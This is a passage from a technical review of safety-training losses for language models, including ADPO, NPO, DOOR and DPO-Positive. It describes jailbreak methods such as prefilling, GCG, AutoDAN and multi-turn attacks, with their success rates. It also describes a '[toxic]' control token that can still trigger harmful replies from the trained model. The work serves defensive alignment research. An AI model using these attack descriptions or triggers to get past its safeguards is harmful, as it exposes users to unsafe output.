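SafeDPO and BSO penalise unsafe responses already in a preference dataset. Adversarial DPO (ADPO) adds to each pair a third response, which the model generates when signalled to be toxic, and trains the model to make that response less likely. Kim and Lee's 2024 paper introduced the method and is an early source of the claim that an explicit penalty stabilises DPO. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) also report "better training stability" for a different method that learns from harmful samples. The survey by Liu and colleagues uses the acronym ADPO both for Kim and Lee's method and for an unrelated one that selects which comparisons to send to annotators.

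### From dialogues to triples

Kim and Lee first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on normal and toxic dialogues. The normal ones came from Anthropic's preference dataset. About 8,000 toxic ones came from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset for which crowd workers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and then labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Kim and Lee kept dialogues that ended in an unsafe reply and added a control token, "[toxic]", after the user's last message. This trained the model to reply harmfully when the token is present and normally when it is absent. They call the model prompted with this token the inner toxic model. It has the same weights as the ordinary model, so it needs no separate training run.

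For the next stage they took Anthropic dialogues that they had held back from fine-tuning and removed the last reply from each. The model then wrote two ordinary replies, one at a temperature of 1.0 and one at 1.5, and a toxic reply at 1.5 with the token added. (Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At 1.0 the model follows its own probabilities, and at higher values it picks unlikely words more often.)

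Kim and Lee used a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat model to compare the two ordinary replies. They told it to choose the more coherent and helpful reply, to avoid toxic or evasive replies, and to prefer the more concise one if the two were equal. It could also answer "PASS" if both replies were good or neither was, and Kim and Lee then discarded the pair. Otherwise, the reply it picked became the chosen response and the other became the rejected one. ADPO trains on triples made up of the chosen, rejected and toxic replies.

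The labelling model is never given the toxic reply, so that reply counts as toxic only because of how it was generated. In a sample triple from Kim and Lee, a user wants to learn "how to do crystal meth". The chosen reply declines because it is illegal. The rejected reply agrees to share what it knows and asks for clarification. The toxic reply disclaims any experience with methamphetamine and offers to talk about psychedelic drugs instead, which is bad but hardly worse than the rejected reply. One example cannot show how often this happens. Anyone repeating the procedure would do well to run a safety classifier over the toxic replies before training on them.

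The replies also differ in sampling temperature. Text sampled at 1.5 is usually less coherent than text sampled at 1.0, so the labelling model probably chose the reply sampled at 1.0 more often. If so, many triples contrast one reply sampled at 1.0 with two sampled at 1.5, and the policy can reduce its loss by learning to write less erratically, regardless of what it learns about harm. Sampling all three replies at the same temperature would remove this ambiguity.

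### Why the toxic responses come from the model itself

Kim and Lee hypothesise that a model learns more from toxic responses "within its capability range" than from responses it could not have written. This is plausible because penalising a text the model would almost never produce changes little in what users see, and the unsafe replies it does produce may stay as likely as before. Kim and Lee also claim that sharing one set of weights keeps the toxic replies in the same distribution as the normal ones, which is too strong because the token is meant to change the distribution. The two kinds of reply share a style and a level of ability, but a reply that is common with the token may be very rare without it.

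Kim and Lee report no runs that use toxic replies from another source, so they do not test the hypothesis. Later work supports a related idea. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 safety prompts but different sources for the responses. They sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies. Models were safest when trained on their own responses, with a reward model picking the best and worst to form each pair. They were least safe when a stronger model or a human had supplied the chosen response. The source made little difference on general benchmarks.

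This result concerns the chosen response more than the toxic one. In the least successful pairings, the rejected response came from the model being trained and only the chosen response came from elsewhere. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also concerns the chosen response, comparing refusals written by humans with refusals the model wrote itself after a system prompt told it to refuse. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The model's own refusals had neither effect. Both findings support ADPO's practice of sampling the chosen response from the model, which ordinary DPO can adopt without adding a penalty term.

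DPO can also fail with self-generated pairs. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make small Brazilian-Portuguese models refuse harmful requests. At least one attempt used pairs that the model had generated. The developers warn that DPO "can train perfectly and change behavior by zero" when there is little data and the model has a strong habit of complying.

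### The loss

ADPO's loss contains two margins. The first, $m_{\text{pref}}$, is DPO's reward margin between the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, with the usual reference model and beta. The second, $m_{\text{tox}}$, compares the chosen response with the toxic response $y_t$. It has its own coefficient, gamma, and the inner toxic model $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ takes the place of the reference model:

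$$m_{\text{tox}}=\gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}\right].$$

The loss adds the two margins inside one sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(m_{\text{pref}}+m_{\text{tox}}\right)\right].$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen fine-tuned model without the token, and $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ is the same model with it. ADPO therefore needs no more models in memory than DPO, but it scores more text: three responses under the policy, two under the reference model and two under the toxic model. A developer can compute the frozen model's scores once, before training.

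The term $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)$ is the policy's probability of the toxic response when the token is absent. No term in the loss acts directly on the trained model's behaviour when the token is present, so a user who knows the token might still get toxic replies. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their fine-tuning creates a risk of deliberate or accidental activation, and advise developers to monitor the model's outputs and restrict its use. A developer could also remove the token from users' messages, but that would not protect a model whose weights are public.

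### Testing the derivation

Kim and Lee derive this loss from RLHF, as DPO does, but the derivation fails at several points. They start from the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_{\text{tox}}}\left[p(x,y_t)-D_t\right],$$

which the policy should maximise. The function $p$ gives unsafe responses a high penalty, and $D_t$ is gamma times the KL divergence between the policy and the toxic model. The intention is to lower the penalty and move the policy away from the toxic model.

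The penalty has no effect on the policy's training, because it is averaged over responses from the toxic model. That model is frozen and $p$ is a fixed function, so the average does not depend on the policy, and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. In the previous section's penalised objective, the average ran over the policy's own responses, so the policy could reduce the penalty by giving fewer unsafe responses.

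That leaves only $D_t$ to penalise toxicity, but its sign is wrong in the next step. Kim and Lee replace the divergence with the log-ratio $\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}$ and keep averaging over the toxic model's responses, whereas a KL divergence from the policy to the toxic model would require an average over the policy's responses. Their expression therefore equals $-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tox}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This is never positive and reaches its maximum of zero when the policy matches the toxic model, so this part of the objective, taken literally, trains the model to be toxic.

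Next, Kim and Lee combine all the terms into the average logarithm of a fraction, which the policy should minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)^{\gamma/\beta}}{\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)^{\gamma/\beta}\right)e^{(r(x,y)-p(x,y_t))/\beta}}\right].$$

Kim and Lee say that the minimum requires the numerator to equal the denominator. The corresponding step in *Direct Preference Optimization* is valid because the sum $Z(x)$ turns the denominator into a probability distribution, which makes the average a KL divergence plus a constant. ADPO's fraction has no such sum, and neither its numerator nor its denominator is a probability distribution. Its average logarithm can fall below zero, so equality is not a minimum. Kim and Lee argue that the optimal policy's probabilities add up to one, but this does not make a ratio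 of two such probabilities add up to one.

Equality is usually impossible in any case. For it to hold for every combination of $y$ and $y_t$, the policy would have to be proportional to two different things at once:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_{\text{tox}}(y\mid x)\,e^{p(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

The left-hand expression is the usual RLHF optimum. The right-hand expression is the toxic model with extra weight on the responses with the highest penalties; this is the same sign error as before.

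Kim and Lee reverse another term when they solve for the reward. The main text and the appendix both contain $\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)}$, which grows as the toxic response becomes less likely, but in the next line of the published appendix the fraction is upside down. This change carries through to the appendix's final loss, which amounts to $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{pref}}-m_{\text{tox}})$, although Kim and Lee call it equivalent to the loss in the main text. Implementing the appendix version will train the model to prefer the toxic response to the chosen one, so the main text's version is the one to use.

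Correcting that line gives the right loss but doesn't explain the last step. Kim and Lee apply the Bradley–Terry model to two combined scores, $r(x,y_w)-p(x,y_t)$ and $r(x,y_l)-p(x,y_w)$. The labelling model only compared $y_w$ with $y_l$, and nobody judged these combinations. The difference between the scores also grows when the chosen response has a higher penalty and the toxic response a lower one, so $p$ acts as a second reward even though it is called a penalty.

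Repairing the objective would not rescue the derivation. Suppose that $D_t$ were a true divergence, averaged over the policy's responses, and that gamma were smaller than beta. The objective would then have a proper optimum, proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}\,e^{r(x,y)}}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}}\right)^{1/(\beta-\gamma)}.$$

Fitting the labelled comparisons to this policy gives a loss in which the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both have the coefficient $\beta-\gamma$ and the toxic response does not appear. If $\gamma$ were at least $\beta$, the optimum would put all its probability on one response. ADPO's loss therefore does not inherit DPO's link to RLHF, and $\gamma$ is not the coefficient of a KL penalty in any objective that yields ADPO's loss.

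### Two comparisons in one sigmoid

A loss can be sensible without a valid derivation, and ADPO's loss is easier to justify directly than through its derivation. It has two ordinary DPO margins, one against the rejected response and one against the toxic response. Raising either margin lowers the loss, so training pushes in the intended direction.

If the chosen response is compared independently with the rejected response and the toxic one, under Bradley–Terry models with margins $m_{\text{pref}}$ and $m_{\text{tox}}$ respectively, then $\sigma(m_{\text{pref}}+m_{\text{tox}})$ is exactly the probability that it wins both comparisons, given that it wins both or loses both.

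This exclusion lets a large margin in one comparison hide an error in the other. The table compares ADPO with a loss that gives each comparison its own sigmoid and adds the results. The weights are those on the gradient at that point in training.

| | $m_{\text{pref}}$ | $m_{\text{tox}}$ | ADPO loss | ADPO weight | Loss with two sigmoids | Weights with two sigmoids (preference, toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
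| No preference learned yet | 0 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.50, 0.04 |
| Rejected response favoured | −1.2 | 3.2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.77, 0.04 |
| Toxic response favoured | 3.2 | −1.2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.04, 0.77 |

In the second row, the policy has moved in the wrong direction on the labelled pair. DPO would give that pair a weight of 0.77, but ADPO gives it 0.12 because the policy already has a good margin on the toxic comparison. The third row matters more for safety, because a good margin on the labelled pair hides a wrong margin on the toxic comparison. ADPO's loss is the same in both rows, so someone monitoring a run has to plot the two margins separately. Using separate sigmoids avoids this masking. Some methods instead keep the penalty outside the preference comparison. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), for example, places a penalty on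 the reference model's most likely response.

ADPO also shares a weakness with SafeDPO. The toxic response is the dispreferred one in every triple, so the preference looks certain, and the loss keeps falling however large $m_{\text{tox}}$ becomes.

### The gradient and the starting weight

Kim and Lee do not give the gradient of their loss, but it takes only two steps to derive. Write $\ell_w$, $\ell_l$ and $\ell_t$ for the policy's log-probabilities of the three responses. The frozen models contribute only constants, so the total margin is

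$$M=m_{\text{pref}}+m_{\text{tox}}=(\beta+\gamma)\,\ell_w-\beta\,\ell_l-\gamma\,\ell_t+\text{constant}.$$

Differentiating $-\log\sigma(M)$ then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-M)\left((\beta+\gamma)\nabla_\theta\ell_w-\beta\nabla_\theta\ell_l-\gamma\nabla_\theta\ell_t\right)\right].$$

Each update pushes the chosen response up with a coefficient of $\beta+\gamma$, and the rejected and toxic responses down with coefficients of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. All three share the gradient weight $\sigma(-M)$. Because the upward coefficient equals the sum of the downward ones, the loss stays the same if all three log-probabilities fall by the same amount, as in DPO. The chosen response's probability may therefore not rise, even though its coefficient is the largest.

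DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5. In ADPO, $m_{\text{pref}}$ is also zero at the start but $m_{\text{tox}}$ is not, since the toxic model has the token in its prompt and the policy does not. Suppose that the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability 6 higher than the toxic model does, and gives the toxic response one 10 lower. These two figures are invented for illustration. With a gamma of 0.2, the value in Kim and Lee's best ADPO run,

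$$M=0.2\times\left(6-(-10)\right)=3.2,\qquad\sigma(-3.2)\approx 0.04.$$

The next table shows the push on each response at the first step, calculated as the weight multiplied by the coefficient. Beta is 0.3, again as in that run.

| | Starting weight | Chosen | Rejected | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | +0.150 | −0.150 | none |
| ADPO | 0.04 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.008 |
| ADPO with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ | 0.50 | +0.250 | −0.150 | −0.100 |

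For this triple, the toxic model makes every push about 13 times smaller but keeps their proportions the same. SafeDPO's safety margin has the opposite effect, raising the starting weight of a mixed pair almost to 1. The loss also starts at only 0.04. Wang and colleagues found that models with a loss close to zero early in training tended to be unsafe, because easily separated responses let a model rely on superficial cues. In ADPO, the low loss can come from the choice of reference, so it isn't evidence that training is succeeding or failing.

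The starting weight differs from triple to triple. If the log-ratios were +1 and −2 instead of +6 and −10, the weight would be 0.35, about nine times as high. ADPO therefore gives more weight to triples whose toxic response is not much less likely without the token. This fits Kim and Lee's hypothesis, since the model is relatively likely to give these toxic replies in ordinary use. But supposedly toxic replies that are harmless will often fall into the same group.

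Length also affects a triple's starting weight, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. A log-ratio of −10 could come from 40 tokens at −0.25 each. A toxic response of 120 tokens with the same average would have a log-ratio of −30, and its triple would start with a weight of 0.0007. Detailed harmful instructions tend to be longer than insults, so triples containing them may have very little influence on training.

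For the same reason, a larger gamma does not always make the penalty stronger. In the example, raising gamma from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the starting weight to 0.0003. The push on the toxic response falls from 0.008 to 0.0002, because the weight shrinks by a much larger factor than gamma grows.

### What an adaptive optimiser cancels

With plain gradient descent, weights this small would make ADPO's first steps much shorter than DPO's, which could by itself make a run look more stable. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which largely remove this difference. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by a constant $c$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $c$, so the step stays the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).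 If ADPO only made every gradient 13 times smaller, training with Adam would hardly change. Kim and Lee do not name their optimiser, so a difference in step size is a possible but unconfirmed explanation for their result.

The cancellation is only partial. *Unit Scaling* (2023) specifies that the factor must remain constant over all steps, but ADPO's weight changes with every triple and every update. Adam cannot restore the balance between a triple with a weight of 0.35 and another with 0.04, because it receives only their combined gradient. The weights also shrink at different rates. When the total margin grows by 1 from its starting value, DPO's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27 (54% of its initial size), while ADPO's weight in the example falls from 0.039 to 0.015 (38%). Adam's average of squared gradients still includes the earlier, larger gradients, so a faster decline in the gradients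 can shorten the steps for some time.

A control that uses the ordinary reference model in both margins would separate these effects from the penalty itself. Every triple would start at a weight of 0.5 and keep the direction of its gradient, as in the last row of the table. If this version trained as smoothly as ADPO, the benefit would come from the toxic response; otherwise, it would come from the way the toxic model reweights the data.

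## Separate loss terms that push unsafe responses down or hold safe ones up

SafeDPO and ADPO both put their penalty inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, together with the preference comparison. A developer can instead leave the DPO loss unchanged and add a separate term. Either kind of term can lower the probability of an unsafe response or keep the probability of a safe one from falling.

### Inside the sigmoid or beside it

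Let $P$ be a penalty that grows when the policy does something unwanted, such as giving an unsafe response a high probability. With $m$ as the reward margin, the two designs are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=-\log\sigma(m-P),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{beside}}=-\log\sigma(m)+\lambda P,$$

and their gradients are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=-\sigma(P-m)\left(\nabla m-\nabla P\right),\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{beside}}=-\sigma(-m)\nabla m+\lambda\nabla P.$$

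A penalty inside the sigmoid shares its gradient weight with the preference comparison. When the margin $m$ is well above $P$, this weight is small and both have little effect, even if $P$ is still large. For example, a pair with a margin of 6 and a penalty of 3 has a weight of only 0.05. Adding the penalty as a separate loss term keeps it at its full strength $\lambda$ whatever the margin, which avoids the masking that affects ADPO. But the sigmoid then no longer limits the penalty, so $P$ needs a separate limit.

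The coefficient $\lambda$ also has to put the DPO loss and the added term on a common scale. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's log-probability starts with a magnitude of $\beta/2$, or 0.05 when $\beta = 0.1$. An added term with a gradient of magnitude 1 is therefore 20 times stronger at the first step unless $\lambda$ reduces it.

A loss term that pushes unsafe responses down needs a limit more than one that holds safe responses up. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a term can raise a safe response only so far. But it has no lower bound, so a term that lowers an unsafe response will keep changing the model indefinitely unless its gradient fades.

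### Pushing a response down

The simplest way to make an unsafe response $y_u$ less likely is to reverse supervised fine-tuning and minimise its log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\min}=\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x).$$

This loss has no minimum. Its gradient is the gradient of the response's log-probability, with a weight that stays at 1 even when the response already has a one-in-a-billion chance. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, call this method gradient ascent because it increases the ordinary training loss.

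In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) attribute what they call catastrophic collapse to the constant push. They tested plain minimisation on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on all the authors, they tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them and compared the result with a model that had not been trained on those authors. At 1%, plain minimisation came closest to matching the comparison model at the sixth update, then deteriorated rapidly. With larger shares, it never came close enough to count as meaningful forgetting, and its outputs tended to become gibberish. Stopping early can limit the damage, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

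The unlikelihood loss works on single tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_t\log\left(1-\pi_\theta(y_{u,t}\mid x,y_{u,<t})\right).$$

The downward push on a token's log-probability has weight $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The weight is 99 for a token at 99%, 1 at 50% and 0.01 at 1%, so the push fades as the token becomes improbable. The large weights are less of a concern than they seem, because the push on the raw score that the model converts into a probability equals $p$ and so never exceeds 1.

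In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues designed the unlikelihood loss to reduce repetition. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next token. In these continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Penalising tokens that had already appeared in the context reduced the share to 28.3%. A further 1,500 updates, half of them penalising repeated phrases in the model's own continuations, reduced it to 5.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

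A token-level loss suits repetition because one can identify the token that begins or continues a repeat, but harm can rarely be traced to a single token. Instructions for entering a neighbour's house consist mostly of ordinary words, and the loss pushes hardest on the words to which the model assigns the highest probability, such as the end of a stock phrase. Applying the same formula to the probability of the whole response would avoid this but have almost no effect, because at a log-probability of −40 the weight is about $4\times10^{-18}$.

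Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a replacement for plain minimisation, does work on whole responses. It is the DPO loss with the chosen response deleted and the result multiplied by $2/\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u\mid x)}\right).$$

The weight on the gradient of the log-probability is now

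$$w=2\,\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u\mid x)}\right).$$

The weight $w$ starts at 1, as in plain minimisation. With a beta of 0.1, the weight drops to 0.54 when the log-probability has fallen by 10, and to 0.01 when the log-probability has fallen by 50. A smaller beta makes the weight fall more slowly, and as beta approaches zero, NPO becomes plain minimisation.

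To see how much the fading matters, suppose each update lowers the log-probability by exactly its weight. After 10, 100 and 1,000 updates, plain minimisation has lowered it by 10, 100 and 1,000, and NPO at a beta of 0.1 by about 8, 29 and 53. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, a much simpler model, when there are more parameters than examples and the inputs barely overlap. The distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under plain minimisation, and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Their theorem does not cover language models, and even in the simple case the parameters never stop moving entirely under NPO.

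The TOFU results match the theory. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to forget 5% of the fictional authors, only versions of NPO passed their test for meaningful forgetting, averaged over five seeds. At 10%, only NPO with an added loss on the data to be kept passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Up to a point, that extra loss also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the structure of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts.

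The best unlearned models answered questions about the removed authors with fluent but false statements. Unlearning calls for this, but safety training does not. A user who asks about a drug overdose needs a refusal or sound advice, and a loss term that only pushes responses down cannot specify either.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* compares NPO and the unlikelihood loss directly, though on general helpfulness. It penalises the reference model's own answer, generated by taking the likeliest token at each step, and applies the penalty only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The paper tests an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares answers and the win rate is corrected for length. Plain DPO scored 41.84%, compared with 41.36% when the unlikelihood loss was added and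 43.94% when NPO was added. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model, scored highest at 46.35%.

Each penalty's score is the best from a grid search, which inflates the scores somewhat, and the gap between DPO and the unlikelihood loss is too small to mean much. SimNPO's lead is more interesting for safety work. Its weight on a response depends on how probable the response is now, whereas NPO's depends on how far that probability has fallen since training began. SimNPO therefore gives less weight to text the model would hardly ever write. But the penalised answers in this test were not selected for being harmful or even bad, and the paper leaves safety benchmarks to future work.

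### DOOR: refusal training plus NPO

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR) in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. DOOR replaces the DPO loss with NPO on harmful responses and a term that makes refusals more likely. They justify dropping the DPO loss with two criticisms of its gradient.

The weight DPO gives a pair's gradient shrinks as the model learns to favour the refusal over the harmful response. At a beta of 0.5, the weight falls below 1% once the log-probability of the refusal has risen by 10 relative to that of the harmful response. DPO then has almost no further effect on the pair, although the refusal may still be improbable in absolute terms.

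The other criticism concerns all the responses outside the pair. Let $s_y$ be the raw score of response $y$. The gradient of its log-probability has two parts:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla s_y-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla s_{y'}\right].$$

When training only raises a refusal's log-probability, the gradient has two parts. The first raises the refusal's score, and the second lowers the scores of all other responses. DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the refusal's, so the second parts cancel. This raises the refusal's score and lowers the rejected response's, but doesn't directly control the scores of other responses. A third response can then gain probability at the refusal's expense.

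Zhao, Cai and colleagues also describe DPO as suppressing harmful responses more than it reinforces refusals. Their formula does not show this, because it pushes the scores of refusals and harmful responses equally in opposite directions. Their measurements support the claim better, since the DPO model gave refusals a lower probability than the original model did when the response had a harmful beginning.

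Those harmful beginnings are central to the method. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, for example "Step 1:" and a few words of instructions, and lets the model continue. Models that refuse readily at the first word often carry on once an answer is under way. DOOR therefore trains the model to refuse midway. It takes the first few tokens of a harmful response, with the number chosen at random, places them at the start of the model's turn and raises the probability of the refusal from there:

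$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,\,y_{u,<k})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(y_u).$$

Here $y_s$ is the safe response and $k$ marks where the harmful text breaks off. If no harmful text precedes the refusal, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)+w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x),$$

with NPO's weight $w$. Since $w$ is 1 at the start, the first step points in the same direction as DPO's, and the second parts of the two gradients still cancel. The methods separate later. DPO reduces both pushes together, while DOOR reduces only the push on the harmful response and continues to raise the refusal.

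A variant, W-DOOR, weights each token of the refusal separately. The weight is larger where a DPO-trained model assigns the token a higher probability than the reference model does. This tends to emphasise words such as "cannot" that turn an answer into a refusal.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on 400 harmful prompts and 400 harmless examples. The original models wrote the refusals. The harmful answers came from a copy fine-tuned on 110 harmful examples, a separate model that serves the same purpose as ADPO's inner toxic model. People checked every response. The harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the total loss.

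The table gives attack success rates for the Llama model, judged by GPT-4o-mini. GCG appends an optimised string to a request, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts that avoid refusals, and the multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages.

| | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
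| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

Compared with the row for refusal training, adding the NPO term lowered the success rates of GCG and AutoDAN by 4 to 5 percentage points on this model. Nearly all of the protection against prefilling came from learning to refuse midway through a response. On Gemma, NPO also lowered the success rate of GCG, from 15.6% to 10.6%, but changed the prefilling and AutoDAN rates by at most half a point.

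DOOR achieved little against multi-turn attacks. On Llama, its result differed from that of refusal training alone by about two of the 94 test conversations, and on Gemma it did slightly worse. W-DOOR did better on Gemma, where attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the original model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few long conversations.

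The GCG, AutoDAN and multi-turn attacks were all built against the original models and then reused, which made them easier to withstand than attacks aimed at the trained model. Representation rerouting, a defence that alters a model's internal activations when harmful content appears, also beat DOOR on three of the four attacks. It held GCG to 4.5%, AutoDAN to zero and multi-turn attacks to 21.3%, but let 33.8% of prefilling attacks through. It had an advantage on GCG and AutoDAN because its training data resembled HarmBench, the source of the prompts for both.

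DOOR lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by about one point on Llama and three on Gemma, while DPO lowered Gemma's score by almost six. Llama refused 41% of XSTest prompts both before and after DOOR training, compared with 44% after W-DOOR and 46% after DPO. Zhao, Cai and colleagues attribute some over-refusal to the midway training, because a response cut off at a random point may not contain anything harmful yet. They also tried simply minimising the likelihood of the harmful responses, and accuracy on general benchmarks dropped sharply, as expected from the TOFU results.

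The models that resisted attacks best had also moved furthest from the original model on harmful prompts. Their changes extended further into the response, while DPO changed mainly the first few tokens. This is a correlation across a handful of methods, but it suggests that following the usual advice to stay near the reference model, by adding a term that holds every response close to it, could prevent some of the safety gain.

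### Holding the chosen response up

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early remedy for likelihood displacement. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}}=-\log\sigma\left(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\right),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. As long as the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, this is ordinary DPO. Once it falls below that level, the penalty switches on and multiplies the upward push on it by $1+\lambda$ relative to the downward push on the rejected response.

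In the first worked example, DPO gave updates A and B the same loss. Adding the penalty with $\lambda=5$ leaves the loss at 0.26 for update A but raises it to 1.54 for update B, which made the chosen response less likely.

The penalty is inside the sigmoid, however, so a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-probability can still offset it. In update B, that log-probability would have to drop to −80 instead of −55 to bring the loss back to 0.26. Cho and colleagues make the general objection that driving the rejected response's probability to zero still minimises the loss, even if the chosen response has lost probability. How much this matters depends on $\lambda$, because the rejected response has to lose $1+\lambda$ units of log-probability to offset each unit the chosen response loses. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024),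 the original experiments used values from 5 to 500. At 500, the penalty acts almost like a fixed floor under the chosen response's log-probability.

The other remedy from 2024 stands beside the sigmoid. It adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Meta used this term for its Llama 3 models with a coefficient of 0.2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says it preserves the desired format and prevents the log-probability of chosen responses from falling, which "helps further stabilize DPO training". Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because including them could lead to repeated endings or abrupt stops. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a small model for grading other models' answers, also used the term, with a coefficient of 1 chosen after trying 0.5 and 1.

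With the added term, the upward push on the chosen response is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha$. The first part, which comes from DPO, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while $\alpha$ stays constant. Cho and colleagues point out that with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 1, the added term is at least ten times as large as DPO's. They argue that this pulls the model away from the reference model and makes overfitting more likely. In their illustration with two response probabilities, the loss behaved like plain DPO at an $\alpha$ of 0.01 or 0.1, worked as intended at 1 and became extreme at 10.

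These values depend on whether the code sums the log-likelihood over tokens or averages it. At a beta of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.2 starts out four times as strong as DPO's push if the code sums, but 50 times weaker if it averages over a response of 200 tokens. A coefficient from another project can be reused only if both programs compute the term in the same way.

The more serious safety danger is that both remedies keep the chosen response likely even when it is unsafe. GPT-4o-mini labels most chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, and a log-likelihood term on those would train the model to write them. Developers should apply such a term only to responses labelled safe, or after SafeDPO's data rule has removed or swapped the unsafe chosen responses.

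Cho and colleagues propose limiting the rejected response's influence instead. Their Bounded-DPO replaces its probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

The mixture's probability for the rejected response stays above $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$ however improbable the policy makes that response, so making it less likely can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. For a dataset with a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, or at least half when $\lambda=0.5$.

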